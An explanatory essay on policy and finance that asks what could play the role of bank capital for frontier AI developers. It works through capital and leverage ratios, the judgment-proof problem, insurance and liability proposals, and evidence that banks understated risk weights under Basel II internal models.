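# What could play the role of bank capital for a frontier AI developer?

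## What bank capital does, and what a substitute would have to do

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. When a bank loses money, the shareholders' stake shrinks first, and depositors and other lenders lose only once that stake is gone. Banks generally prefer to borrow most of what they lend, so governments require them to raise a minimum share of their funding from owners. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, sets the international version of this requirement, which national regulators turn into law.

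Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. As with banks, a bad enough failure at one of them could cost other people far more than its owners stand to lose. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make the companies bear more of that cost, including compulsory insurance and liability shared across the industry. Whether any of these could substitute for bank capital depends on what bank capital does, which public debate often gets wrong.

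### Capital on the balance sheet

One side of a bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, mostly loans and securities. The other lists where the money to buy them came from. Some is borrowed, including deposits, and the rest comes from shareholders. In a review of *The Bankers' New Clothes* by Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, Cochrane (2013) wrote that a bank typically borrows 97 dollars to make 100 dollars of loans. Shareholders supply the other 3. If borrowers then default on 2 dollars, the bank has 98 of assets against 97 of debt, and the shareholders have 1 left. If borrowers default on 5, the bank has 95 of assets but still owes 97. The shareholders have nothing left, and the lenders, a deposit insurance fund or the taxpayer bears the remaining 2 dollars of loss.

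Capital is the shareholders' claim on a bank's assets, whereas cash is one of those assets. Many people confuse the two, which the Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* attributes to news reports and official documents that describe banks as "holding" or "setting aside" capital. A family that buys a house for 300,000 dollars with 60,000 of its own money has 60,000 of equity in the house, even though it has spent the cash. Admati (2015) calls the comparison with a rainy-day fund "patently false", because a capital requirement concerns only the source of a bank's funding. A bank can lend a shareholder's dollar exactly as it lends a borrowed one, as a Cato Institute review of her book with Hellwig points out.

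The distinction between setting money aside and raising it from shareholders matters for an AI developer. If a regulator told a developer to put a billion dollars into a locked account, the developer could not spend that money on chips, but it would be available after an accident. If the regulator instead told the developer to raise a billion from shareholders rather than lenders, the money would buy chips, and the victims of an accident would have to claim against whatever the chips then sold for. A startup that raised nearly all its money from venture investors would easily pass a bank-style capital test and might still have little money to compensate victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) observes that most of such companies' assets are either intangible (algorithms, brand, know-how) or staff who can leave. These assets tend to lose their value in a bankruptcy.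 A substitute for capital therefore has to supply loss-absorbing resources, meaning money or enforceable promises that victims can draw on when harm occurs, before they or the state bear the cost.

### Two ratios and an example bank

Regulators measure a bank's capital in two ways:

Risk-based capital ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure

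Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' equity, plus some other instruments that absorb losses while the bank stays open. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage, the risk weight, that reflects the asset's assumed riskiness, and adding up the results. Total exposure is measured without risk weights, generally using gross accounting values. It includes derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments as well as ordinary assets, and for the most part is not reduced for collateral or guarantees.

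The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* set minimums, as shares of risk-weighted assets, of 4.5 percent for common equity, 6 percent for Tier 1 capital and 8 percent for total capital, which also counts some lower-ranking instruments. A conservation buffer adds 2.5 percent, so a bank needs Tier 1 capital of 8.5 percent to pay dividends freely, and the world's most systemically important banks need more. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard also sets a minimum of 3 percent of total exposure, a cruder backstop for when the risk-based requirement comes out too low. In the United States, the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists a leverage ratio of 4 percent, with a supplementary ratio of 3 percent for larger banks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the rules that US regulators have proposed or finalised since 2025 would together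 reduce the capital that banks must have.

Consider a bank with 100 of assets:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| Company loans | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 44 |

A Tier 1 requirement of 8.5 percent on risk-weighted assets of 44 comes to 3.74. The 3 percent leverage ratio applies to the whole 100 and comes to 3. The bank must satisfy both, so the higher, risk-based requirement binds. If risk-weighted assets fell below about 35.3, the leverage ratio would bind instead.

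These weights match an earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which gave top-rated governments 0 percent, loans fully secured on homes 35 percent and companies without a credit rating 100 percent. The Committee now sets the weight for ordinary home loans between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the size of the loan relative to the property's value. A loan for 60 to 80 percent of the home's value has a weight of 30 percent, and one for 80 to 90 percent has a weight of 40 percent, so 35 percent still works as an illustration. With a supervisor's approval, a bank may replace parts of the standard table with estimates from its internal models. Some banks have used this freedom to skew the results in their favour.

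### What the 3.74 does

Most obviously, it absorbs losses. The example bank could write off an eighth of its company loans completely before its depositors lost anything.

Capital also gives the owners something to lose, which makes them less willing to take bad risks. Suppose the bank can make a bet that gains 4 or loses 6 with equal probability. The bet loses 1 on average, so owners who had to cover every loss would refuse it. But shareholders with only 2 at stake would take it, because they would gain 4 or lose 2, an average gain of 1, and the lenders would bear the other 4 of the loss. With the regulatory amount of 3.74 at stake, the shareholders' average gain drops to 0.13. With 6 at stake, they would bear the whole loss and refuse the bet. The regulatory amount therefore removes most of the incentive to take this bet, but one with larger possible gains and losses could still appeal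 to shareholders.

Capital requirements also make it more expensive for a bank to grow by adding riskier assets. Another 10 of government bonds adds nothing to the example bank's risk-based requirement, while another 10 of mortgages adds about 0.30 and another 10 of company loans adds 0.85. People have long disagreed about how much of a burden this is. Bankers say that equity is expensive because shareholders demand a higher return than lenders do. Admati (2024) replies that debt looks cheap to a bank because it shifts some of the bank's costs and risks to other people, and because the tax system favours it. The disagreement matters less for deterrence, because the bank's owners pay more for risky growth either way. If Admati is right, they are taking on a cost that other people used to bear.

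Capital also gives supervisors time. A bank whose common equity falls below 7 percent of risk-weighted assets stays open and keeps lending, but it must retain part of its earnings instead of paying dividends, buying back shares or handing out discretionary bonuses. The retained share starts at 40 percent and rises in steps to 100 percent as common equity approaches the 4.5 percent minimum. Suppose the example bank has common equity of 3.08, other Tier 1 instruments of 0.66 and enough lower-ranking instruments to satisfy the rule on total capital. If it loses 0.6 on company loans, its common equity falls to 2.48, about 5.7 percent of the remaining 43.4 of risk-weighted assets, and it must retain 80 percent of its earnings. Its supervisor has a reason to intervene while the bank can still pay everyone. The Basel Committee adds that a depleted bank may not use an expected recovery to justify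 continuing generous payouts, and that shareholders, other providers of capital and employees must bear the risk that the recovery never comes.

All this depends on a bank's losses falling on its own balance sheet. When a borrower defaults, the loan loses value, equity falls by the same amount, and the accounts show it. If an AI developer's model helps somebody disable a power grid, the developer loses nothing at that moment. The damage falls on strangers and reaches the developer's balance sheet only if a court, a statute or a contract puts it there. Without some form of liability, no amount of equity would absorb the harm. The developer's accounts also might not give a supervisor any warning beforehand.

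### When damages exceed what a company owns

Liability law makes a party pay for the harm it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. A party that cannot pay the full damages it may owe therefore has too little reason to prevent the harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company worth $10 million has a product with a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage. A precaution costing $1 million would halve that chance. This is worthwhile for society, since it cuts the expected damage by $5 million. But the company can never pay more than the $10 million it has, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only $500,000, and a company that cares only about its own money will not buy it. A company worth $30 million would save $1.5 million in expected payments and would buy it. If the accident still happened,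 though, the richer company's victims would be left about $70 million short.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls these two failures underdeterrence and undercompensation. They may need different remedies, because owners can have enough at stake to take sensible care and still have far too little to pay everyone they might hurt.

According to Trout, T. Randolph Beard qualified the basic result by pointing out that a company near insolvency spends on care partly with money that victims would otherwise have received. In the example, a 5 percent chance of an accident remains after the precaution, and in that event the company would have lost the million to claimants anyway. The precaution therefore effectively costs its owners 950,000 dollars, which does not change the decision. Shavell noted that the effect weakens as accidents become less probable,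 so it does little to reduce the problem for rare catastrophes. Trout also reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the underlying problem.

One remedy in this literature is a legal requirement that anyone who carries on a dangerous activity own a minimum amount of assets, which closely resembles a capital requirement. The main alternative is compulsory liability insurance. On Trout's reading, theory doesn't show that either is better in general. Minimum assets may work better where the company mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance where it mostly controls how severe the accident will be. A frontier developer plausibly influences both, through the safeguards it builds into a model and its decisions about who can use the model and for what.

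### The size of the losses

Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He argues that AI could contribute to something worse than either, by helping an attacker spread a more contagious virus or compromise infrastructure on a larger scale, and that no AI company could pay for that much damage on its own. Neither figure is a forecast of AI damage, and a developer would owe only the part of a loss for which the law held it responsible.

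Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, starts from a much smaller sum of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. He compares it with what the developers had in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they might raise the money from investors if the investors were not scared off. Those finances are now out of date, and some firms may have changed places. Companies would find it harder to grow enough to cover losses at the upper end of the scale. A loss of 16 trillion dollars is more than fourteen times the surplus of roughly 1.1 trillion that Trout gives for all property and casualty insurance in the United States.

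The two men disagree less than they seem to, since they have different disasters in mind. But Trout thinks that for the large developers, other distortions matter more than an inability to pay: the race for market share, the benefit that one company's safety research gives its rivals, and overconfidence among founders. If he is right, imitating bank capital by giving owners more to lose will correct only part of their behaviour.

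Nothing could absorb the loss from the very worst outcomes. Trout accepts that extinction is commercially uninsurable, but he hopes that the same precautions would reduce both extinction risk and the risk of smaller catastrophes whose damages could be paid, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If so, a financial requirement could help reduce extinction risk, but only through deterrence.

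### Questions for each candidate

Bank capital absorbs losses on the bank's own assets, up to an amount stated in its public accounts. For a substitute at an AI developer, one has to find out whether the money would reach injured outsiders at all, how much there is, and whether they would first have to win a lawsuit.

Bank capital influences how managers run a bank because it puts shareholders' money at risk, and shareholders have some power over managers. A compensation fund paid for by taxpayers would help victims but give an AI developer no reason to be careful. An insurance premium that stayed the same however the developer behaved would do little better.

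A capital requirement has to be measured against something. In the example, the figure of 3.74 is meaningful only relative to the 44 of risk-weighted assets and the 100 of total assets. Lenders have long records of how often mortgages and company loans default. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, or an agreed unit for adding up the danger of several models, so a regulator would have to choose a proxy, such as training compute, revenue or safety test results.

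A substitute for bank capital would also have to settle who measures the risk. In banking, total exposure comes largely from ordinary accounts, the standard risk weights come from a regulator's table, and the bank supplies any internal risk models. A frontier developer usually knows more about its AI models than any regulator or insurer does, and under most of these schemes it would pay less if the models' measured risk were lower.

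## How banks lowered their measured risk under Basel II

An AI developer that reported the riskiness of its own models would be in much the same position as the large banks that began calculating their own risk weights for loans in 2007. Until then, regulators had set those weights. The first Basel agreement, of 1988, had only five, from 0 to 100 percent, and assigned the highest to almost every loan to a company. A loan to a company that was nearly certain to repay therefore required as much capital as a loan to one that might fail within the year. Since the weaker company would pay more interest, a bank could increase its profits without raising capital by lending to riskier companies.

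The Basel Committee tried to remove this incentive in its second agreement, Basel II. Banks could keep the standard weights or apply to use internal models, their own statistical estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Capital requirements would then rise with each loan's risk. The models required expensive systems, so the Committee rewarded banks for adopting them. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that a bank using models would on average need slightly less capital than under the standard weights. A fall in a bank's risk weights after it switched to models therefore does not prove that it cheated.

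Before a German supervisor approved a model, the bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to compare the model's predictions with actual defaults every year and correct the model if they differed.

### From a default estimate to a risk weight

For a home loan, the bank's main estimates are the probability *p* that the borrower will default within a year and the share *L* of the loan that the bank would then lose. The Basel Committee's formula first converts *p* into a stressed default rate *s*, the share of similar borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

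s = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √0.85]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.15 is the Committee's assumption about how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The risk weight is then:

Risk weight = 12.5 × L × (s − p)

Subtracting *p* removes the losses of an average year, which a bank should cover from its interest income. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8 percent, the minimum total capital ratio.

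Suppose a bank expects to lose a quarter of any mortgage that defaults. If it estimates that 1.2 percent of its borrowers will default in a year, the stressed default rate is about 12.5 percent and the risk weight is about 35 percent. If it instead estimates 0.35 percent, the stressed rate falls to about 5.2 percent and the risk weight to about 15 percent.

The example bank from the previous section had 40 of mortgages with a risk weight of 35 percent. If its supervisor approves a model that lowers the weight to 15 percent, the mortgages' risk-weighted amount falls from 14 to 6. The bank's total risk-weighted assets fall from 44 to 36, and its Tier 1 requirement falls from 3.74 to 3.06, even though it still has the same mortgages.

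The bank can keep the spare 0.68 of capital and report a capital ratio of 10.4 percent instead of 8.5. Alternatively, it can lend another 8 to companies without raising any money from shareholders, or pay the 0.68 out to shareholders and borrow to replace it. The payout also gives shareholders more reason to gamble. They would have 3.06 at stake instead of 3.74, so their average gain from the bet described earlier would rise from 0.13 to 0.47.

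If only 0.35 percent of the borrowers did default in a normal year, the standard weight was too high and lowering it was reasonable. But a bank with worse borrowers and an optimistic model would report the same 15 percent.

For loans to companies, the formula also depends on the loan's remaining term, and the approach has two versions. Under the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose and how much the borrower would owe at the time of default. In both, as the probability of default increases, the risk weight rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Lowering a company's estimated default probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the risk weight nearly four times as much as lowering it from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, according to figures in an earlier version of Behn, Haselmann and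 Vig (2015). A bank that wanted to hold less capital would therefore gain most by understating the default probabilities of borrowers that already looked safe.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II to test whether banks' estimates of default risk changed once capital requirements depended on them. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use models, and these accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During that time, the banks estimated default probabilities for both approved and waiting portfolios, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the approved ones. The German central bank's credit register, which covers exposures of at least 1.5 million euros, recorded both the estimates and the defaults that followed.

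The 2015 version gives these figures for the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012:

| | Portfolios awaiting approval | Approved portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults in the approved portfolios than in those awaiting approval, but more occurred. Their estimates for the approved portfolios were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low, a large error when the average estimate is 1.8 percent. Their estimates for the portfolios awaiting approval were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates for the approved portfolios, they would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, or 76 percent more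 than the rules required.

The two groups of portfolios might have differed in ways unrelated to capital. Banks generally started with the parts of their business where they had the most data, although this should have made the estimates for approved portfolios more accurate. The economists therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank had its loan in an approved portfolio and the other did not. Both banks were estimating the probability that the same company would default in the same year, which should not depend on collateral or other loan terms. Yet the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank where it determined the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

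The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, since they charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The credit register does not contain interest rates, so the economists had to work them out from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only about 11,800 observations. The 2021 version describes the rates on approved portfolios as similar or higher when it compares loans to the same company. A bank might also charge more because it has little competition in that part of the market.

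But competition would not easily explain where the errors were largest. Banks understated defaults most for companies with low estimated probabilities of default, where doing so reduced required capital most. They also reported lower estimates when they were short of capital, or when loans made up a large part of their business. In the 2015 version, Behn and colleagues reject the explanation that supervisors' rules had made the models too rigid to keep up with events, because the gap between risk weights and actual losses was wider under the advanced approach, which gave banks more freedom.

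When an existing loan moved into an approved portfolio, its estimated probability of default did not change significantly, so managers do not appear to have gone through the loan book marking down the risks. The understatement was mainly in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, a loan officer who learns something worrying about a company has less reason to record it when doing so makes the loan more expensive for the bank. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about explicit manipulation or outright fraud. They show that estimates became less accurate when banks gained from low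 ones, but their data cannot show what anyone at a bank intended.

The reform also helped the largest banks grow. Banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the extra credit was worth the loss of capital.

### Banks short of capital

The German data covers one country and mostly large loans to companies. In *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) used bank-level data on 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all of which eventually received approval to use models. After approval, the banks' risk-weighted assets fell relative to their total assets, and they fell most at banks with little capital.

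In a 2013 version of the paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche put the average fall in risk-weighted assets at 2.9 percentage points, from about 51.5 to 48.6 percent of total assets. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 percent without issuing new shares. They consider four possible reasons for the fall. Banks might have moved into safer assets, or the new models might have measured risk more accurately than the old categories did. The models might have contained honest mistakes, or the banks might have chosen assumptions that produced low risk estimates.

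A move into safer assets may explain part of the fall. When the two economists controlled for the types of loan each bank made, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. But few banks publish this breakdown, so the sample shrank to 148 observations and the test was weak. Weakly capitalised banks in this sample still reported a significantly larger fall than stronger banks did.

The idea that models measured risk more accurately fits badly with what happened to the banks that failed, merged under pressure or needed a rescue between 2007 and 2010. Measured risk rose before the collapse at the banks still using standard weights, as one would expect. It did not rise at the banks using models, so supervisors did not get the warning they should have had from the ratio.

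Mariathasan and Merrouche found no increase in bad loans at the weakly capitalised banks. This is evidence against honest mistakes as the explanation, because banks with faulty models should have misjudged their customers and made more bad loans. They admit, however, that weakly capitalised banks may simply have been slower to classify loans as bad. They also found that risk weights fell less in countries with stronger external auditing and more where a supervisor had many model-using banks to oversee, whereas honest mistakes should not depend much on how closely banks are checked.

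These results are consistent with manipulation, but they are less direct evidence of it than the German results. Mariathasan and Merrouche could not compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower, and their data includes a financial crisis that hit weak banks hardest. They conclude that strategic modelling explains part of the fall.

Another German study provides evidence about motive. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, found that banks reported lower default probabilities for their borrowers when they had more risk in their trading business, although a bank's trading risk does not affect whether its borrowers default. The effect was strongest at banks close to their capital minimum and appeared only under the advanced approach. A typical increase in trading risk lowered the reported default probability by 0.03 percentage points, but because the risk-weight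 curve is steep, this cut the average risk weight by about 3.6 percentage points. Abbassi and Schmidt consider that the banks were using the discretion regulators allowed, not abusing it. For example, a bank could choose whether to estimate defaults for current conditions or for the average of a business cycle. Such choices left banks with less capital, even if all of them were legal.

### JPMorgan's new model

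Regulators had allowed banks to model the risk of their trading since the 1990s. Banks generally used value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in twenty. They use it to calculate capital requirements and to limit how much risk their traders can take.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, exceeded its value-at-risk limit. Its traders in London, one of whom became known as the London Whale, had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which reduced its reported value at risk from 132 million dollars to 66 million, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This put the office back within its limit,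 and the traders kept adding to their positions. In May the bank returned to the old model. The bank eventually lost more than 6 billion dollars on the positions.

JPMorgan's internal investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The mistake was honest, but the office had wanted a lower number and had pressed for quick approval, and people seldom look hard for errors in a result they hoped for. Statistical studies such as Mariathasan and Merrouche's treat mistakes and manipulation as rival explanations, but in this case the two are hard to separate.

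### The case for internal models

The banks' best argument for using models is that a single standard risk weight for all companies encourages lending to the riskiest of them, and that models partly corrected this. In Germany, the banks that used models increased their lending most to companies with low estimated default probabilities, as the Basel Committee had intended. But the estimates were most misleading for these companies.

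The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for large banks, commissioned a defence of the models from the consultancy Europe Economics. *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016) examined the changes that banks had made to their models. If banks were gaming the rules, those with little capital or a high cost of capital should have made changes that helped them more than other banks' changes did. The consultants found no such pattern. They concede that this does not rule out manipulation by an individual bank, but say the result is inconsistent with widespread manipulation.

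They also cite a Basel Committee estimate that about 75 percent (elsewhere "up to three quarters") of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche report a similar result from the European Banking Authority's 2013 comparison of 89 banks, in which fundamentals left almost 30 percent of the variation unexplained. Not all of the unexplained variation comes from manipulation, because national supervisors apply the rules differently and competent modellers can disagree.

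This is good evidence that risk weights contain real information, but it does little to show whether they are high enough. If two banks' loans deserve average weights of 20 and 40 percent, and both banks understate their risk by a quarter, they will report 15 and 30 percent. The gap between the reported weights then comes entirely from a real difference in risk, even though both banks have too little capital.

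The consultants' own test has a similar limitation. They looked for suspicious changes to models, whereas Behn and colleagues found the largest errors in the estimates for new loans and no significant change in those for old ones. A bank could have that problem without changing a model in a way the consultants would notice. The consultants' study is therefore evidence against crude tampering, but it does little to answer Behn and colleagues' findings from Germany.

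### Why low estimates paid

Banks supplied the risk estimates that determined how much capital they needed. Many had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors did not have enough staff to examine them all at once. Mariathasan and Merrouche suggest that regulators could calculate the parameters themselves. This would be expensive, but the estimates would no longer come from the banks, which gain from low ones. Regulators have mostly limited how far low estimates can reduce a bank's capital requirement instead, using the leverage ratio and the output floor. The output floor stops modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standardised approach.

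It also took a long time to show that an estimate was wrong. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 companies and reports a default probability of 0.5 percent when the truth is 1 percent. It predicts one default a year, but on average there will be two. A bank whose prediction of one default was accurate would also see two or more in about a quarter of all years, so a supervisor could hardly object. After ten years there would be about 20 defaults where the bank had predicted 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. Even that calculation assumes that defaults are independent, when in fact they cluster in recessions, so a bank can blame a bad run on the economy. Behn and colleagues could detect the problem sooner because they had data on tens of thousands of loans from 45 banks. An AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder to check this way.

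A lower estimate, by contrast, saved money as soon as the supervisor approved the model, and it helped banks in trouble most. After the loss of 0.6 described in the previous section, today's rules would require the example bank to retain 80 percent of its earnings. If it then won approval to weight its mortgages at 15 percent, its risk-weighted assets would fall from 43.4 to 35.4, and its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets would rise from 5.7 percent to just over 7 percent. The bank could immediately resume paying full dividends, even though it would take years to find out whether the 15 percent weight was right.

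## The leverage ratio as a backstop

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee's Basel III agreement added a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposure. A bank cannot reduce this requirement by using optimistic models. The United States already had a leverage ratio, but this was the first international one. The Committee added the output floor in 2017.

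### The example bank under all three rules

The example bank, with 30 of government bonds, 40 of mortgages and 30 of company loans, needed 3.06 of Tier 1 capital when its model gave mortgages a risk weight of 15 percent. Suppose the model now gives them 5 percent. The formula in the previous section produces this weight if the bank estimates that about one borrower in 1,250 will default in a year, assuming it loses a quarter of each mortgage that defaults. Risk-weighted assets fall to 32 and the risk-based requirement to 2.72. The leverage ratio still requires 3 percent of the bank's total assets of 100, so the bank needs 3.00.

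The output floor has no effect yet, because 72.5 percent of the bank's standardised risk-weighted assets of 44 is 31.9, just under the 32 it reports. If the bank also gets approval to weight its company loans at 60 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall to 20 and its risk-based requirement to 1.70. The floor then raises risk-weighted assets to 31.9 and the requirement to 2.71, which is still below the 3.00 required under the leverage ratio.

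| | Standard weights | Mortgages at 5% | Mortgages at 5%, company loans at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets before the floor | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| Risk-based requirement before the floor | 3.74 | 2.72 | 1.70 |
| Risk-based requirement after the floor | 3.74 | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Leverage requirement | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Tier 1 capital the bank needs | 3.74 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The leverage ratio restores some of the deterrence that the low estimates removed. With 1.70 at stake, shareholders would gain 1.15 on average from the bet described in the first section, which wins 4 or loses 6. They would gain 0.50 with 3.00 at stake, and 0.13 with 3.74.

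The leverage ratio also reduces the reward for low risk estimates. Without it, cutting the mortgage weight from 15 to 5 percent would save the bank 0.34 of capital. With it, the same cut would save 0.06, and any further cut would save nothing. The economist Jürg Blum modelled this effect in 2008 and found that a leverage requirement can encourage honest reporting where supervisors cannot reliably detect or punish dishonesty (discussed in Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*). Owners with more of their own money in the bank have less to gain from hiding a gamble, and a supervisor can take more from a better-capitalised bank if it is caught.

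### Which ratio predicted failure

The crisis of 2007 to 2010 made it possible to check whether such a crude measure is a good indicator of a bank's health. A 2012 paper by Mariathasan and Merrouche covers 589 banks in 16 countries. Of these banks, 178 went bankrupt or went through a public recapitalisation, nationalisation or forced merger. The paper compares how well the leverage ratio and the average risk weight (risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets), both taken from the banks' accounts for 2005 and 2006, predicted these failures.

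At the end of 2005, when few people expected a crisis, a bank's average risk weight predicted failure better than its leverage ratio did. A bank whose average risk weight was 10 percentage points higher was about 2.4 percentage points more likely to fail, other things being equal, while the leverage ratio had no detectable relationship with failure. A year later, when the danger was more visible, the leverage ratio was the better predictor. Each extra percentage point was associated with a probability of failure about 4 percentage points lower, and the relationship between risk weights and failure had become weak. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that risk weights are informative in normal times but that weak banks manipulate them as trouble approaches.

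The paper's abstract calls the average risk weight the "risk-weighted asset ratio", which is easy to mistake for the risk-based capital ratio. The risk-based capital ratio at the end of 2006 did predict failure, though apparently less well than the leverage ratio.

The comparison between countries supports the paper's explanation. Both measures helped to predict failure in both years in the United States, Japan and South Korea, which adopted Basel II later, and the reversal appeared only in the countries that adopted it early. But according to the paper's timeline, most of the early adopters did not require full use of the advanced approaches until the end of 2007, a year after the later set of accounts. Approved models therefore cannot easily explain the whole change, although banks may have been preparing for the new rules. The 2005 data also looks odd, because the average risk weight in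 the full sample doubles from 30 to 60 percent within a year, while the paper's quarterly figures for listed banks show no such jump.

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the pre-crisis capital ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The 37 banks that later failed or needed government intervention had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-based ratios did not differ significantly.

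This is good evidence for the leverage ratio at the banks that used the most complex models. But Mariathasan and Merrouche found that among banks with more than $50 billion of assets, neither the leverage ratio nor the average risk weight predicted failure in either year. The two studies used different samples, definitions of failure and control variables, and with so few large banks, these choices could easily change the result.

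Haldane and Madouros also examined about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. In this sample, the risk-based ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. They also suggest that the leverage ratio these banks already had to meet may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, which the risk-based ratio would pick up. On the evidence from both papers, a regulator would do better to keep both ratios than to rely on one.

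### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros argue that a complicated measure of risk can go wrong even if nobody manipulates it, because it may require estimating many quantities from little data. Such a model fits chance patterns in past data as if they would last, which statisticians call overfitting.

They illustrated this by generating artificial share prices from a known formula and using models of varying complexity to forecast how much the prices would fluctuate. With less than about two years of daily data, a model with the same form as the true formula forecast worse than a simpler one, because it had more quantities to estimate and the estimates were poor. It needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to outperform a much simpler model.

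They found something similar with the American banks. One model predicted failure from five standard indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. With data on only 100 banks, it did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than liquidity alone.

By their estimate, a large bank's models could contain several million parameters. Yet a typical credit risk model used only 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to cover one full cycle of boom and crisis. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so the same argument would favour simple measures even if every developer reported honestly.

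Haldane and Madouros proposed keeping the risk-based ratio but giving the two ratios more equal standing, putting strict floors under the results of internal models, and perhaps removing the models from regulation altogether. They also thought that 3 percent was too low. They calculated that the world's largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis, and that a threshold of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Both figures come from a single crisis and a few dozen failures, so the same worry about overfitting applies.

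Some economists would rely on a single, much higher ratio. Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, mentions earlier co-authored research that found 15 percent could be viable, and Admati and Hellwig have proposed 20 to 30 percent. At 15 percent, the example bank would need four times its original capital of 3.74.

### What a flat charge costs

A leverage ratio of 3 percent requires the same 0.03 of capital for 1 of government bonds as for 1 of unsecured company loans. This changes a bank's behaviour mainly when the leverage ratio is the rule that binds, which happens when the bank's average risk weight is below a break-even level:

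Break-even average risk weight = leverage requirement ÷ risk-based requirement

For the example bank, this threshold for the average risk weight is 3 ÷ 8.5, or 35.3 percent. Below it, the bank can replace safe assets with riskier ones without needing more capital. Suppose its models assign risk weights of 5 percent to mortgages and 60 percent to company loans. If the leverage ratio were the only backstop, the bank could sell 25.5 of its 30 in government bonds, lend the money to companies, and still need only 3.00 in capital. The output floor limits this exchange to about 4.7, even though the floor's requirement in the table was only 2.71, below the leverage ratio's 3.00. Beyond 4.7, the risk-based requirement rises above 3.00.

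The results for small American banks are consistent with this kind of risk-taking, although Haldane and Madouros could not distinguish it from their other explanation. A much higher flat ratio would allow the same risk-taking but make it less attractive to shareholders. Shareholders with 15 at stake would refuse the bet described earlier.

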